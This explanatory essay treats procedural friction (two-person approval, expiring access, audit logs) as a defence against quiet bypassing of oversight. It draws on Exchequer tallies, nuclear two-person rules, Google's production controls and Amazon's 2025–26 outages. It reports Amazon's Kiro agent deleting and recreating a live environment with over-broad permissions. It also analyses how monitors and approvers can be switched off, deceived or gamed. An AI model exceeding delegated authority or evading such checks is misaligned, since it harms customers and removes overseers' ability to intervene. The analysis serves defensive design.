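# Procedural Friction as a Safeguard Against Bypassing Oversight of Automated Systems

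## What procedural friction is and what it is meant to prevent

Procedural friction is effort, delay, cost or consent that an organisation deliberately requires before somebody can take a sensitive action. Banks use it when they ask for two signatures on a large payment. People who run automated systems use it mainly to protect oversight, meaning the reviews, approvals, monitoring and stop controls that people use to keep a system within set limits. Oversight needs this protection because somebody must always be able to change it, and that person can misuse the power or use it carelessly. For example, monitors break and raise false alarms, so a company has to let someone switch them off.

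Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan a task and software tools to carry it out. A separate monitor checks the agent's actions and halts it when something looks wrong. By 3 a.m. the monitor has halted the agent four times, a customer is waiting, and the engineer on duty is fairly sure the alarms are false. If the engineer has unilateral access (access that one person can use without anyone else's approval), they can turn the monitor off with a single command. The agent carries on, the engineer goes back to bed, and the monitor stays off until someone notices, which could take hours or months.

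Suppose instead that the command works only after a colleague has read the engineer's reason and approved it. The permission expires after an hour, and the monitor then restarts automatically. The system records both names, the reason and the times in an audit log that neither engineer can alter. Turning the monitor off still takes only about ten minutes, but the engineer has to explain the plan to someone who has not spent the night listening to alarms. An engineer with something to hide would have to deceive or recruit that colleague. If the engineer forgets to turn the monitor back on, work goes unchecked for an hour instead of possibly weeks.

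The colleague's approval is a form of multi-party authorisation, which requires at least one authorised person other than the requester to approve an action. The one-hour limit makes the permission time-limited access, which expires automatically after a set period. Google combines the two for its production systems.

Both guard against quiet circumvention, which means bypassing oversight without anyone else agreeing to it or noticing it at the time. The engineer in the example is probably honest and may well be right about the alarms, and the safeguard allows an honest engineer to proceed. An engineer who switched the monitor off in front of the whole team would also have bypassed oversight, but the team could have objected immediately. Quiet circumvention is worse because nobody else knows about it in time to object.

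### Barriers, logs and sludge

A hard barrier makes an act impossible. For example, the company could build its monitor so that no command can stop it while the agent runs. That would stop the 3 a.m. engineer, but it would also leave nobody able to stop a faulty monitor. Barriers suit acts that no one ever has a good reason to take, while friction suits acts that are usually wrong but occasionally necessary. Whether a safeguard works as a barrier or as friction depends on who is trying to get past it. A command that needs two approvals is effectively a barrier to one person acting alone, but two people acting together can get past it in ten minutes.

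A log alone doesn't make an action harder to take, because the command still runs immediately. Logs deter staff a little, since people who expect someone to read the log may hesitate, but an intruder who needs only a few minutes has no reason to care what the company learns hours later. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder considered the suggestion that a reliable record of a breach might replace more elaborate protection, and thought it applied only imperfectly to computers. To turn a log into a check, an organisation has to add after-the-fact review, in which someone who can object to an action or undo it examines what was done.

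The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge*, call needless bureaucracy "sludge". One of their examples, given by the University of Chicago, is a newspaper that lets readers subscribe with one click but makes them telephone during limited hours to cancel. Thaler told Quartz that sludge is defined by "friction and bad intentions."

The newspaper's telephone call and the engineer's call to a colleague work in much the same way, since each makes a person go through someone else, with some inconvenience, to get what they want. But the newspaper earns money from readers who give up, while the company gets a second opinion on whether its agent should run unmonitored. Bad intentions seem too strict a test for sludge inside organisations, since most useless procedures had decent motives. A form that nobody reads is sludge even if a safety committee designed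 it. The more useful test is whether a step makes anyone examine a request more closely, or makes a bad request harder to carry out.

A step can also fail that test after passing it for years. One cause is approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve many mostly harmless actions pay less attention to each one. Another is that staff start looking for ways around a procedure they find maddening. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to be easy enough that people would routinely apply it correctly. Deliberate friction is in some tension with that principle, and the usual way to ease the tension is to reserve friction for the few actions that warrant it.

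### Who might get past the checks

The people most likely to bypass a safeguard are staff, and they presumably do so more often to meet a deadline than out of malice. A small extra step, such as answering a colleague's question or entering a reason, is often enough to make a hurried person reconsider. Logging the person's name also discourages anyone acting dishonestly.

An intruder with a stolen account is harder to deal with, because the software cannot distinguish the intruder from the employee who owns the account. If that employee has unilateral and permanent access, so does the intruder. Multi-party authorisation forces the intruder to steal a second account or persuade a real colleague to approve. Time-limited access makes a stolen account less useful, since it has permissions only during the hours for which somebody has granted them.

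An AI system can also act beyond its permission without any hostile purpose. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish which agent is making a request from whether a person has delegated that particular action to it, two questions that ordinary software tends to conflate. For example, an agent may hold a credential for a whole customer database because one of its tasks needs it, then use it in a different task for which nobody gave it authority, and the database will accept the request because the credential is valid.

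The same review drew on 89 primary sources from 2023 to 2026 to look for deployments in which every consequential action by an agent could be traced to a person, stayed within what that person had delegated, and could be challenged afterwards. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that reliably had all three properties from end to end. Without these controls, many organisations could not easily tell if an agent had overstepped, though the review does not measure how often agents do. Surapani and colleagues consider authorisation good when a person can hand over a bounded task, see what the agent did with it, step in while the work is running and contest the result. With the monitor off at 3 a.m., the company cannot see the work and loses most of its chance to step in.

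People already have fewer opportunities to intervene with agents than with older software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, cites the finding of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that failures by agents pose distinctive risks for this reason.

Friction does not burden staff, intruders and AI systems equally, so a safeguard that works on staff may do very little against software. Having to write a reason slows down a tired engineer, but a language model can produce many plausible reasons in seconds. A delay greatly hinders an intruder because every hour raises the chance of discovery, but it may not hinder an AI agent at all. Friction is useful against an AI system when it requires something the system cannot supply itself, above all the consent of a person whose account it does not control.

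### Origins in accounting and nuclear weapons

Accountants had the idea long before computers existed. *Evolution of Western Internal Control Theory* traces it to the treasury of ancient Egypt. Mepham (1986) explains in *Accounting control* that the word "control" is a contraction of "counter roll", a duplicate record used to validate the entries in the main one. The English Exchequer, the royal treasury, used this method in the twelfth century, and Mepham reprints an account of its procedure by the judge Sir Geoffrey Gilbert, published in 1738.

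A person paying money in handed it to a teller, who wrote the sum on a strip of parchment and threw the strip down a pipe into a separate room, the Tally Court. There an official cut notches for the sum into a stick, a clerk copied the parchment into a book, and another official read the stick back while the clerk checked it against the book. The chamberlains then split the stick, gave one half to the payer and kept the other. Gilbert also explained that the office that charged a debtor was separate from the office that took the money because, if one office did both, its officials and the debtor might collude to record less than was due. Stealing a payment therefore took several people in more than one room, even if none of the officials was naturally suspicious.

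The sticks outlasted their usefulness and became sludge. The Exchequer abolished them only in 1826, and in 1834 officials burning the leftover sticks in a stove set fire to the House of Lords and destroyed both houses of Parliament. Charles Dickens told the story in a speech against red tape. Mepham concludes more narrowly that the sticks were obsolete but the principle of having one official check another was sound, which seems right.

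Modern auditors call the principle separation of duties. A clerk may both prepare payment vouchers and issue cheques, but may never issue the cheque for a voucher he prepared. Hay (1993) records in *Internal control* that by 1936 the practice was standard enough in the United States for the American Institute of Accountants to define "internal check and control". Clark and Wilson later argued for the same separation in commercial computing, where it means that no one may carry out a sensitive function alone, according to the University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security*.

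The two-person rule for nuclear weapons arose from a different worry, about what one person might do by accident or in a disturbed state of mind. The United States introduced it in the late 1950s. According to *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, firing any nuclear weapon then required two people to act at the same time, which lowered the risk from a single deranged officer.

The origin of the idea is less clear. Iklé (1958), in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, proposed locks on the weapons themselves. In a recollection published in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), Iklé added that his study had also recommended two people at all critical controls, and that General Curtis LeMay ordered every recommendation into effect. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia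 National Laboratories*, a history by a weapons-laboratory engineer who took part in this work, gives more weight to an Air Force study group. In January 1958 that group noted that one person with the right knowledge and intent could set off the warhead it was examining, or any other it had studied. One of its members, Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, concluded that hardware alone could not provide the very high level of safety needed, so disciplined behaviour by personnel had to supply the rest. Both accounts rely on participants' memories, and the idea may well have come from several people, but the accounts agree that neither locks nor people would be enough alone.

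The two-person rule needs detailed requirements to make the second person useful. The Air Force marks out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Under the rules of the US Air Force (2020), each person must know the task's safety requirements, be able to spot a wrong act promptly, and step in to stop it. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team. Seals on certain switches and covers break if anyone tampers with them, and an unexplained broken seal leads to an investigation. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* notes that the two keys in missile silos are too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed.

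The US Air Force has also changed how it describes the aim of the two-person concept. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) said the concept was meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" an unauthorised act. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which replaced that instruction, says the aim is to "minimize and detect" opportunities for such acts. The newer wording fits the practice better, because both versions let personnel depart from the concept when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. The 2020 version adds that they must report the event to the wing's weapons safety office. War exercises do not count as emergencies.

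Neither tradition restrains the people at the top very well. The two-person rule restrains those who handle nuclear weapons, but the president can order their use without anyone else's consent, as *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, points out. Similarly, a 1987 American commission quoted by Hay observed that some fraudulent financial reporting involved transactions under management's direct control, entirely outside the system of internal accounting controls.

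### Four questions to ask of any safeguard

Saltzer and Schroeder already had many of the terms needed to compare such arrangements. They preferred mechanisms that need two keys to those that open with one, and they wanted every user to have only the permissions the job requires. They also compared the work needed to get around a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. These ideas, together with their remarks on recording breaches, lead to four questions.

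- Who must agree? A second person adds little without the knowledge to judge the request or the standing to refuse it. It also helps to find out who needs nobody's agreement.
- How long does the permission last? This matters most for an emergency exception, a prepared route past the normal checks for urgent cases, which can turn into the everyday route, as happened with emergency access to patient records in hospitals.
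- What does a bypass cost? The price may be time, money, an accomplice or the risk of discovery, and it has to be a price for the particular party who is trying, whether that is a colleague in a hurry, a thief or a piece of software.
- What trace does it leave? A trace is worth most when the person who left it cannot alter it, and when someone able to object reads it soon enough to do something.

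## Google's production systems: approval by a second person and access that expires

Google has published a fairly detailed account of how it restricts what its own engineers can do to its production systems, the live machines and programs behind services such as Search, Gmail and YouTube. Site reliability engineers keep these systems running and take turns on call for outages. Their job requires the power to stop services, change settings and sometimes reach users' data, so a careless or dishonest engineer could do a great deal of damage.

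Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), two Google engineers, set out the principles in an October 2019 conference talk, *Zero Touch Prod*. That December, Google (2019) announced a paper on its check against unreviewed code. A book, *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, followed in 2020. The fullest description is Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2024. Google staff wrote all of these, so they are better evidence of how the controls are meant to work than of how often they fail.

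### Why permanent access became a problem

Czapiński and Wolafka assumed that a healthy on-call team has 14 people, so 100 services with a team each need 1,400. If each person has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage, the chance of at least one such outage is 1 − 0.999^14, or just under 1.4%, for one team and 1 − 0.999^1400, or about 75%, for all 100 teams. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that engineers make mistakes independently. Still, the risk grows with the number of people who are able to cause an outage, even if each of them is careful.

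They had ordinary mistakes in mind. An engineer might mean to shut down a service in a cluster of machines that has no users but mistype the cluster's name, or might paste a command into the wrong window. Another might write a quick script to delete old data that, because of an error, matches every machine. An intruder who steals an engineer's credentials could do the same things on purpose.

Czapiński and Wolafka proposed that every change to production should go through automation, an advance check by software, or an audited emergency route. Google analysed a sample of its reports on past outages and extrapolated to the rest. It estimated that the system could have prevented or reduced the severity of about 13% of the outages in scope, with savings well above its cost. This retrospective estimate comes from the company that built the controls. It covers automation and speed limits as well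 as approval, so it doesn't isolate the effect of requiring a second person. A study of outages also can't show how many dishonest employees the controls have deterred.

### One request from start to finish

Google gives control of a service to a production role, an identity under which programs run. Members of the role can read, change or delete all the data it owns and run code with its authority. Google could not remove all the members, because someone has to repair the service when automation fails. Instead, a system called access on demand makes engineers "eligible" members, who have none of the role's powers until they ask for them.

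Suppose a storage service is failing and an engineer on its team has to repair a damaged record by hand. The engineer requests temporary membership and gives a business reason. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing production emergency. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues), a chapter of Google's book, recommends asking for a ticket or incident number instead of free text, because software can then check that the ticket exists and concerns the same customer or system. Without that check, a requester can enter any number that looks right.

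Another authorised person then reads the request and approves or refuses it. If they approve it, the engineer holds the role until the grant expires, typically in less than a day. Google monitors these grants, and what engineers do with them, in real time.

Google audits access after granting it. For most services, it periodically looks for patterns in who asked for access and why. Requests for access to "foundational" services, the ones most critical to security, are so rare that a security team examines every grant. The auditors check that the access was valid and look for missing tools that would have made it unnecessary. For example, if engineers keep asking for access to repair damaged records, someone should build a safe command for doing so.

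Barrett and colleagues point out that an auditor from the same team knows the work well enough to notice a colleague opening something they don't need, but may be too friendly to object. An auditor from a central security team is more detached and can connect odd events across teams, but may not understand any one team's work. Google uses teammates mainly to check that people follow good practice and a central team to look for break-ins.

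#### Commands through a restricted proxy

A temporary grant still gives an engineer all of the role's permissions, so Google prefers engineers to work through a safe proxy, a program that runs a fixed set of commands on their behalf. Harmless commands, such as listing how much computing power a service is using, run immediately. Riskier ones, such as deleting files or shutting the service down, need another person's approval. According to Google Cloud, proxies have largely removed the need for temporary grants.

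In its book, Google shows how this works for an engineer who wants to stop a running job:

1. The engineer types the usual command with a short prefix, which sends it to the proxy instead of the server.
2. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group.
3. The command is sensitive, so the proxy waits for someone in a separate group, the administrators' leads.
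4. If a lead approves, the proxy runs the command and sends back the result.

The engineer can't avoid the proxy by connecting directly, because the server refuses direct connections except in emergencies.

Approving a single command is much more useful than approving a temporary grant of access, because the lead sees the exact command and can notice, for example, that it names the wrong cluster. With a temporary grant, the lead has to guess what the engineer will do over the next several hours. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend narrow approvals wherever possible.

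The proxy costs money to maintain. If it breaks, work stops, so Google runs several copies. It would also attract attackers if it had broad powers of its own, so it carries out each request under the identity of the engineer who made it.

Shell access was harder to restrict because engineers can type almost anything into a shell, a command line on the machine that they usually open remotely with a tool called SSH. Google began by logging the commands and searching them for malicious behaviour. But this detects misuse only after it happens, and Google Cloud concedes that a skilled user can evade it. The company then removed shell access for most staff and gave them narrow tools or proxies instead. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure kept it for the most complex faults, but they need someone else's approval to use it.

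### The route through unreviewed code

An engineer who can't reach users' data directly might write a program that copies it, then run that program as part of the service. Google guards against this with Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the software that decides which machines run which programs. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) puts its workload at more than 4 billion containers, or packaged programs, a week, which is too many to inspect by hand.

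Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last revised in May 2024, describes a chain of checks. At least one engineer other than the author must review and approve most new code. An isolated build system then turns the code into a program and signs a certificate that records which source code the program was built from. The certificate includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the program, so altering the program afterwards makes the certificate invalid.

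When someone tries to run the program, Borg compares it with the service's policy before issuing the credentials it needs to communicate with other services. If the program fails the check, Borg won't start it, even if the person has permission to run programs for that service. Another check runs at least once a day and alerts the service's owners to any running program that no longer meets the policy.

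An engineer who wanted to weaken the policy first would need a review for that too, because the policy is itself code. A program's startup settings go through the same process, since a harmless program with the wrong settings can still expose data.

Checking code would achieve little if engineers kept their direct powers over production systems. Czapiński and Wolafka note that an engineer could still shut down a service alone, or bring back an old version with a known security hole. The old version would have passed review when it was new.

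The system also has gaps. Google has less control over changes that outside developers make to the open-source code it imports than it has over changes to its own code. Services without sensitive data may have looser policies or none. Review before deployment also suits some work poorly. Google Cloud gives the example of iterative development of machine-learning code, for which the company uses other controls. That exception could be large for an AI laboratory that wanted to copy the system.

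Lees and Chuvakin write that Google at first recorded violations without blocking them, which avoided disruption but left its operations staff spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually starts blocking violations almost immediately.

### Emergencies and lockouts

Google's emergency rules are strictest for its foundational services, where an engineer needs another person's approval to get access even in an emergency. These services include the systems that manage identities and permissions, so anyone who controlled them could probably give themselves access to much else.

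The rule for unreviewed code is looser, because restoring a broken service may require a fix that nobody has had time to review. A developer can set an emergency flag, write a justification and run the program. The system saves a reference to a copy of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. The daily check also looks for programs started this way. Review therefore happens after the program starts instead of before. The rule is presumably stricter for foundational services, since Google Cloud does not allow anyone to access them alone.

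Customers who enrol in a service called Access Approval can require Google's staff to get their consent before seeing certain data. Google Cloud stated in February 2025 that engineers may skip this step too during an outage. The engineers must still give a reason, and Google's security response team audits the access.

If every action requires approval, a failure of the approval system could lock everyone out at once, because nobody could approve its repair. Google therefore allows one exception, in which a single person may open a shell without approval to end a lockout. The company creates the keys for this through a separate, auditable process and keeps them offline on tamper-resistant hardware, so a remote intruder can't copy them and an employee has to obtain the hardware to use them.

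Google also logs a full transcript of each of these sessions. This is probably the weaker half of the protection, since Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many session-recording tools, and that even a complete transcript may be hard to audit.

The 2019 talk was more permissive. Czapiński and Wolafka suggested that if the approval service was down, an engineer could contact the team that ran it or ask to act alone, giving a written reason. Such a request, they suggested, should probably alert security staff. Google appears to have tightened its rules by 2024, although the talk covered production systems in general and the strictest 2024 rules apply only to some of those systems.

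Barrett and colleagues give more general advice on emergency exceptions, which they call "break-glass" mechanisms:

- Only a small group should be able to use them, generally the site reliability engineers responsible for keeping the service available.
- When the mechanism bypasses checks on a user's identity and device, it should work only from "panic rooms", places with extra physical security.
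- Someone should closely monitor every use.
- The teams responsible for production should test the mechanism regularly, because an emergency is a bad time to discover that it doesn't work.

Google's normal system gives nobody extra trust for being in a company building, but its fallback gives extra trust to people in the panic rooms, an irony that Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. The locked door makes up for some of the missing checks.

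Barrett and colleagues also suggest that a team review the past week's break-glass events at its regular meeting, where colleagues can ask why someone used the emergency route when an ordinary tool would have worked. They expect that without this pressure, emergency access will become routine and audits will become a formality.

### What a dishonest engineer has to do

Suppose an engineer wants to read a former partner's private messages and needs a colleague to approve the access. Each colleague the engineer approaches agrees with chance *q*, reports the approach with chance *r*, and otherwise refuses but keeps quiet. After a quiet refusal the engineer tries someone else. The chance of succeeding with the first colleague is *q*, the chance of succeeding with the second is (1 − *q* − *r*)*q*, and so on. Adding up the whole series gives the chance of finding an accomplice before anyone reports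 the engineer:

*q* / (*q* + *r*)

If 2% of colleagues would agree and 30% would report the request, the engineer has a 0.02/0.32, or about 6%, chance of finding one who agrees before one reports it. The engineer would approach about three people on average, and 94% of attempts would end in a report. With unilateral access, the engineer could have read the messages without approaching anyone.

These percentages are only illustrative. The result depends only on how *q* compares with *r*, so colleagues who refuse and keep quiet don't affect it. If 2% of colleagues would report, the engineer's chance rises to 50%, even though 98% would still refuse to help. An organisation that relies on approval therefore has to make reporting easy as well as hire honest people.

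The calculation also assumes that colleagues are all alike, but a requester can often choose whom to ask. In Google's example, any one of the administrators' leads can approve, so the engineer would presumably start with a friend. If the engineer had many friends, each with a 20% chance of agreeing and a 5% chance of reporting the request, the figure would approach 80%. Choosing the approver at random would prevent this, but that person might be unavailable, for example because they are asleep.

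It is usually easier to deceive an approver than to recruit one. The engineer could invent a fault that requires access to the messages, and a colleague who doubted the story might refuse without suspecting wrongdoing. If half of approvers would believe the story, 5% would report it, and the engineer keeps asking until one or the other happens, the chance of success is 0.50/0.55, or about 91%. Ticket numbers that software can check make lying harder, as do narrow commands that show exactly which data the engineer wants. Lying is easier when approvers are fatigued by requests or rely on the requester's account instead of checking the facts independently.

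Some approvers will see the problem and approve anyway. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who feels unable to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independently audit a share of all approvals.

If Google's staff all use similar centrally managed computers, an attacker who breaks into one may be able to break into another and approve their own request without persuading anyone. Google's book describes an extra defence for very risky operations, in which the requester must also confirm the request on a specially secured phone. This helps against compromised computers but not against a dishonest employee, who will confirm the request on their own phone.

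### What expiry adds

An engineer who receives one 8-hour grant a month holds the privilege for about 1.1% of the month's roughly 730 hours. If each engineer on a team of 14 received one such grant a month, an average of 0.15 accounts would have the privilege at any given moment, compared with 14 under permanent membership.

Expiry protects less well against a thief who keeps access to the account for longer. If the grant comes at a random time, a thief who controls the account for a single moment has about a 1% chance of finding the privilege active. The chance rises to (8 + 24)/730, or about 4%, over a full day and to about 24% over a week. A thief who stays hidden for a month will almost certainly get an opportunity. Expiry therefore works best in a company that detects stolen accounts quickly.

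Expiring access also makes the approval rule more useful. If membership is permanent, an engineer is approved once, perhaps years before a thief steals the account, so the thief never needs approval. If access expires, a thief who finds no active grant has to request one, which gives the approver a chance to notice the theft.

These controls also help honest engineers. Barrett and colleagues observe that someone who accidentally enters a command to delete everything does less harm if they have fewer permissions. But engineers have to wait for approval, especially when the only available approver is busy, and Barrett and colleagues accept that these steps may reduce productivity.

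Google Cloud sells its customers a similar system, Privileged Access Manager. Customers can require two levels of approval, or give selected emergency staff access without approval. They can also let a software account approve requests once it has validated a ticket. This option keeps the time limit and the log but removes the second person, so a requester who can create a ticket that passes validation can get access without anyone else's help.

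### When the requester is an AI agent

Google's engineers now use AI agents to investigate and repair outages. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, January 2026) demonstrates the process with a simulated outage. The agent could choose only from a fixed set of tools, and a policy check could block an action or require approval from two people. The agent proposed restarting a program, and the engineer thought the plan was sound and approved it. The restart failed because the real cause was a faulty configuration. The episode shows that a person can reasonably approve an action as safe without knowing whether it will work.

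Carlesso and Medrano Llamas expected the human step to change as confidence in agents grew, and by May 2026 it had changed for minor incidents. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an agent called AI Operator that carries out repairs by itself in these incidents. The agent still has to wait for an engineer's approval for critical operations.

Google has kept much of the rest of the design. Agents have separate identities from the engineers who build them and receive access only on demand. They can't run repairs directly. A separate control system first simulates the action, confirms that it relates to an open incident and checks for conflicting work. If the risk looks unusually high, the system stops the agent from acting alone and refers the action to an engineer. Staff can also pause every agent's actions at once with a "Red Button".

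In the companion article *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser require agents to meet the same security standards as people and existing systems. Those standards may affect agents differently, though. In a June 2026 interview with Computer Weekly, *Google Cloud unpacks governance challenges of AI agents*, Google Cloud vice-president Michael Gerstenhaber joked that agents, unlike him, are not afraid of getting fired. The threat of being reported deters a dishonest engineer partly because the engineer could lose their job. Reporting an agent matters only if someone then stops the agent. An 8-hour limit is also much looser for software that can issue thousands of commands in that time, which is a good reason for the strict limits on agents' speed that Papapanagiotou and colleagues call for.

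Google is introducing similar controls for its customers' agents. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents starting February 2027* (2026) reports that outside agents connecting to Google's office software must have their own identities, and that users must confirm sensitive actions such as sending emails or changing who can see a file. Cloud customers can require human approval before an agent changes permissions or modifies production systems. In November 2026, Google was still only planning to add expiring approvals to the office software.

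The greater strain may fall on code review, on which Binary Authorization depends. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that line-by-line review cannot keep up with a four- to tenfold increase in code, and that trying to maintain it tires reviewers and leads to rubber-stamping. They want engineers to review designs and policies instead, while separate AI agents write and test the code. Borg can still verify that a program came from reviewed code, but that check will provide less assurance if no person has read the code.

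## Amazon and xAI: review steps that were skipped

Google's servers refuse some sensitive commands until a second person approves them. Amazon and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, expected staff to get important changes reviewed, but in 2025 and 2026 people at both companies made such changes without a review. Some of them had more power than anyone intended. At xAI, someone bypassed the company's existing review process.

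### Kiro and the deleted environment

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage in part of Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the outage lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

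Rebuilding from scratch is a normal way to repair a test system that nobody depends on, but on a live system it leaves customers without the service until the rebuilding is finished. The Decoder, relaying the Financial Times, reports that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. AWS would normally have required approval from a second person, who might well have raised the risk to customers, but the engineer could go ahead without it.

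Amazon disputed the story in a blog post. Corey Quinn, who writes about AWS, dates the post to around 20 February in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026). The company blamed user error, not AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the event extremely limited because it affected one service in one of 39 regions and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Computing, storage and databases kept working.

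An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, and that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". The Financial Times had also reported a second AI-related disruption. Amazon said the claim that this disruption affected AWS was entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

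The two accounts of the December incident are easier to reconcile than the blog post's tone suggests. An engineer had overly broad permissions and passed them to an agent, which used them. Amazon is right that the misconfigured role made the damage possible. With narrower permissions, Kiro could still have made the same bad choice, but the servers would have blocked it. Amazon also has a commercial reason to stress the role, since, as GeekWire points out, it sells AI agents to its customers.

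Kiro's default request for authorisation is a much weaker safeguard than it sounds, because it goes to the engineer running Kiro, who wants the job finished and may already have approved a dozen harmless steps. That engineer also configures which actions Kiro may take. Nobody else has to agree, so this isn't multi-party authorisation, and it gives no protection against an engineer who is mistaken, tired or dishonest.

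Amazon responded by adding several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. This should help even when a role is misconfigured, because an engineer with too many permissions would still need a colleague's approval to use them.

Amazon has not said whether its reviewers approve a period of access or, as Google prefers, each specific change. The difference matters even more with an agent that plans as it goes, because a reviewer who approves an afternoon of access does so before the agent has proposed deleting anything.

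### The retail outages of March 2026

On 2 March 2026, shoppers on Amazon's website and app saw wrong delivery times when they added items to their carts, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*. A worse failure followed three days later, when a six-hour breakdown kept shoppers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

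Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the breakdown began at about 2 p.m. Eastern time on 5 March. Complaints to the outage tracker Downdetector peaked at about 22,000 and had fallen below 650 by 8:16 that evening. Amazon apologised and blamed a "software code deployment", meaning the release of new or changed code onto its live systems.

Downdetector counts only people who report a problem. According to internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV relayed, Amazon lost about 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. Some of those shoppers presumably bought the same things later, so the lost orders overstate the lost sales.

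Business Insider reported that Amazon's internal review found that two-person approval had been missing or bypassed, and that a single operator could make a far-reaching change. AWS had already seen in December what such unilateral access could lead to. But the retail business runs its own systems, and AWS's new peer review requirement evidently did not protect them.

Amazon published another rebuttal on 11 March, describing the outages as separate and unrelated. It said that only one of the incidents reviewed had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon conceded that its systems had let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have. AWS was not involved.

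The wiki incident differed from Kiro's in that the tool had no permissions to misuse. It gave a person bad advice, and the person acted on it. A second engineer who knew the system might have recognised that the advice was out of date, but one who checked by asking the same tool would probably have received the same wrong answer. To be useful, a review of AI-assisted work needs an independent check, made without relying on the first answer.

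It is less clear how much AI contributed to Amazon's wider troubles. Roytburg cites a Financial Times report that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting that was to discuss it. Staff may have been hiding something embarrassing or correcting a claim they couldn't support. Amazon's statement about a single incident concerned a week of outages, while the deleted line concerned a trend of six months or more, so both could be accurate.

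### Ninety days of "controlled friction"

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president then in charge of the technology behind Amazon's shops, discussed the outages with staff on Tuesday 10 March. The Indian Express quotes his promise, first reported by Business Insider, of "temporary safety practices which will introduce controlled friction" in the most important parts of the retail business. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 systems that Amazon ranks as Tier-1 because a failure in them directly affects customers. For each change to one of these systems, an engineer had to:

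1. document the change before deploying it;
2. have two people review it.

Treadwell intended the friction as a stopgap. It would take up engineers' time until software could do more of the checking, and Amazon would meanwhile invest in "deterministic and agentic safeguards". A deterministic safeguard is a software rule that gives the same answer every time, such as one that blocks any change reaching more than a set share of servers at once. An agentic safeguard presumably uses AI agents to examine changes.

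Early coverage described a stricter rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that they did not need this approval, and its blog post said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. These denials are compatible with the 90-day measures, which reportedly applied to changes in critical systems whether or not anyone had used AI to make them.

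Amazon was probably wise to draw the line there. Software can easily detect which system a change affects, but it can't reliably detect whether a person or an AI came up with the change. A rule for AI-assisted changes would therefore depend on engineers admitting that they used AI, and an engineer in a hurry could avoid the senior reviewer by not mentioning it. The rule would also have covered nearly every change. In Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, an interview from June 2026, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that most engineers at Amazon no longer write code line by line.

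If the 90 days ran from the meeting, they ended around 8 June 2026. Amazon has not published any results or said whether it dropped the two-reviewer rule, extended it or replaced it with the promised software, and no news organisation appears to have found out. Treadwell has since moved to AWS, where he took charge of its computing and machine-learning services on 1 August. Garman, Brown and Treadwell announced the move to staff without mentioning the reset, although Garman praised Treadwell for a "culture of operational excellence".

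Garman later told Platformer that teams at Amazon and elsewhere that work mainly through AI spend less time coding and more time "babysitting deployments", because the deployment systems haven't caught up. He described this as a bottleneck to remove but did not connect it with Treadwell's measures, which may have had nothing to do with the delay. Still, when AI makes writing code much faster, any fixed amount of review takes up a larger share of the total time and engineers notice it more, which puts pressure on rules that require it.

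*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) acknowledges another pressure, which came from how some Amazon teams measured engineers' use of AI. They counted tokens (the units of text that models process), or code changes and reviews. The memo calls such metrics deeply flawed and warns that they can do harm when they become targets. Counting code changes gives engineers a reason to skip reviews, and counting reviews gives them a reason to approve changes without reading them, which is harder to detect.

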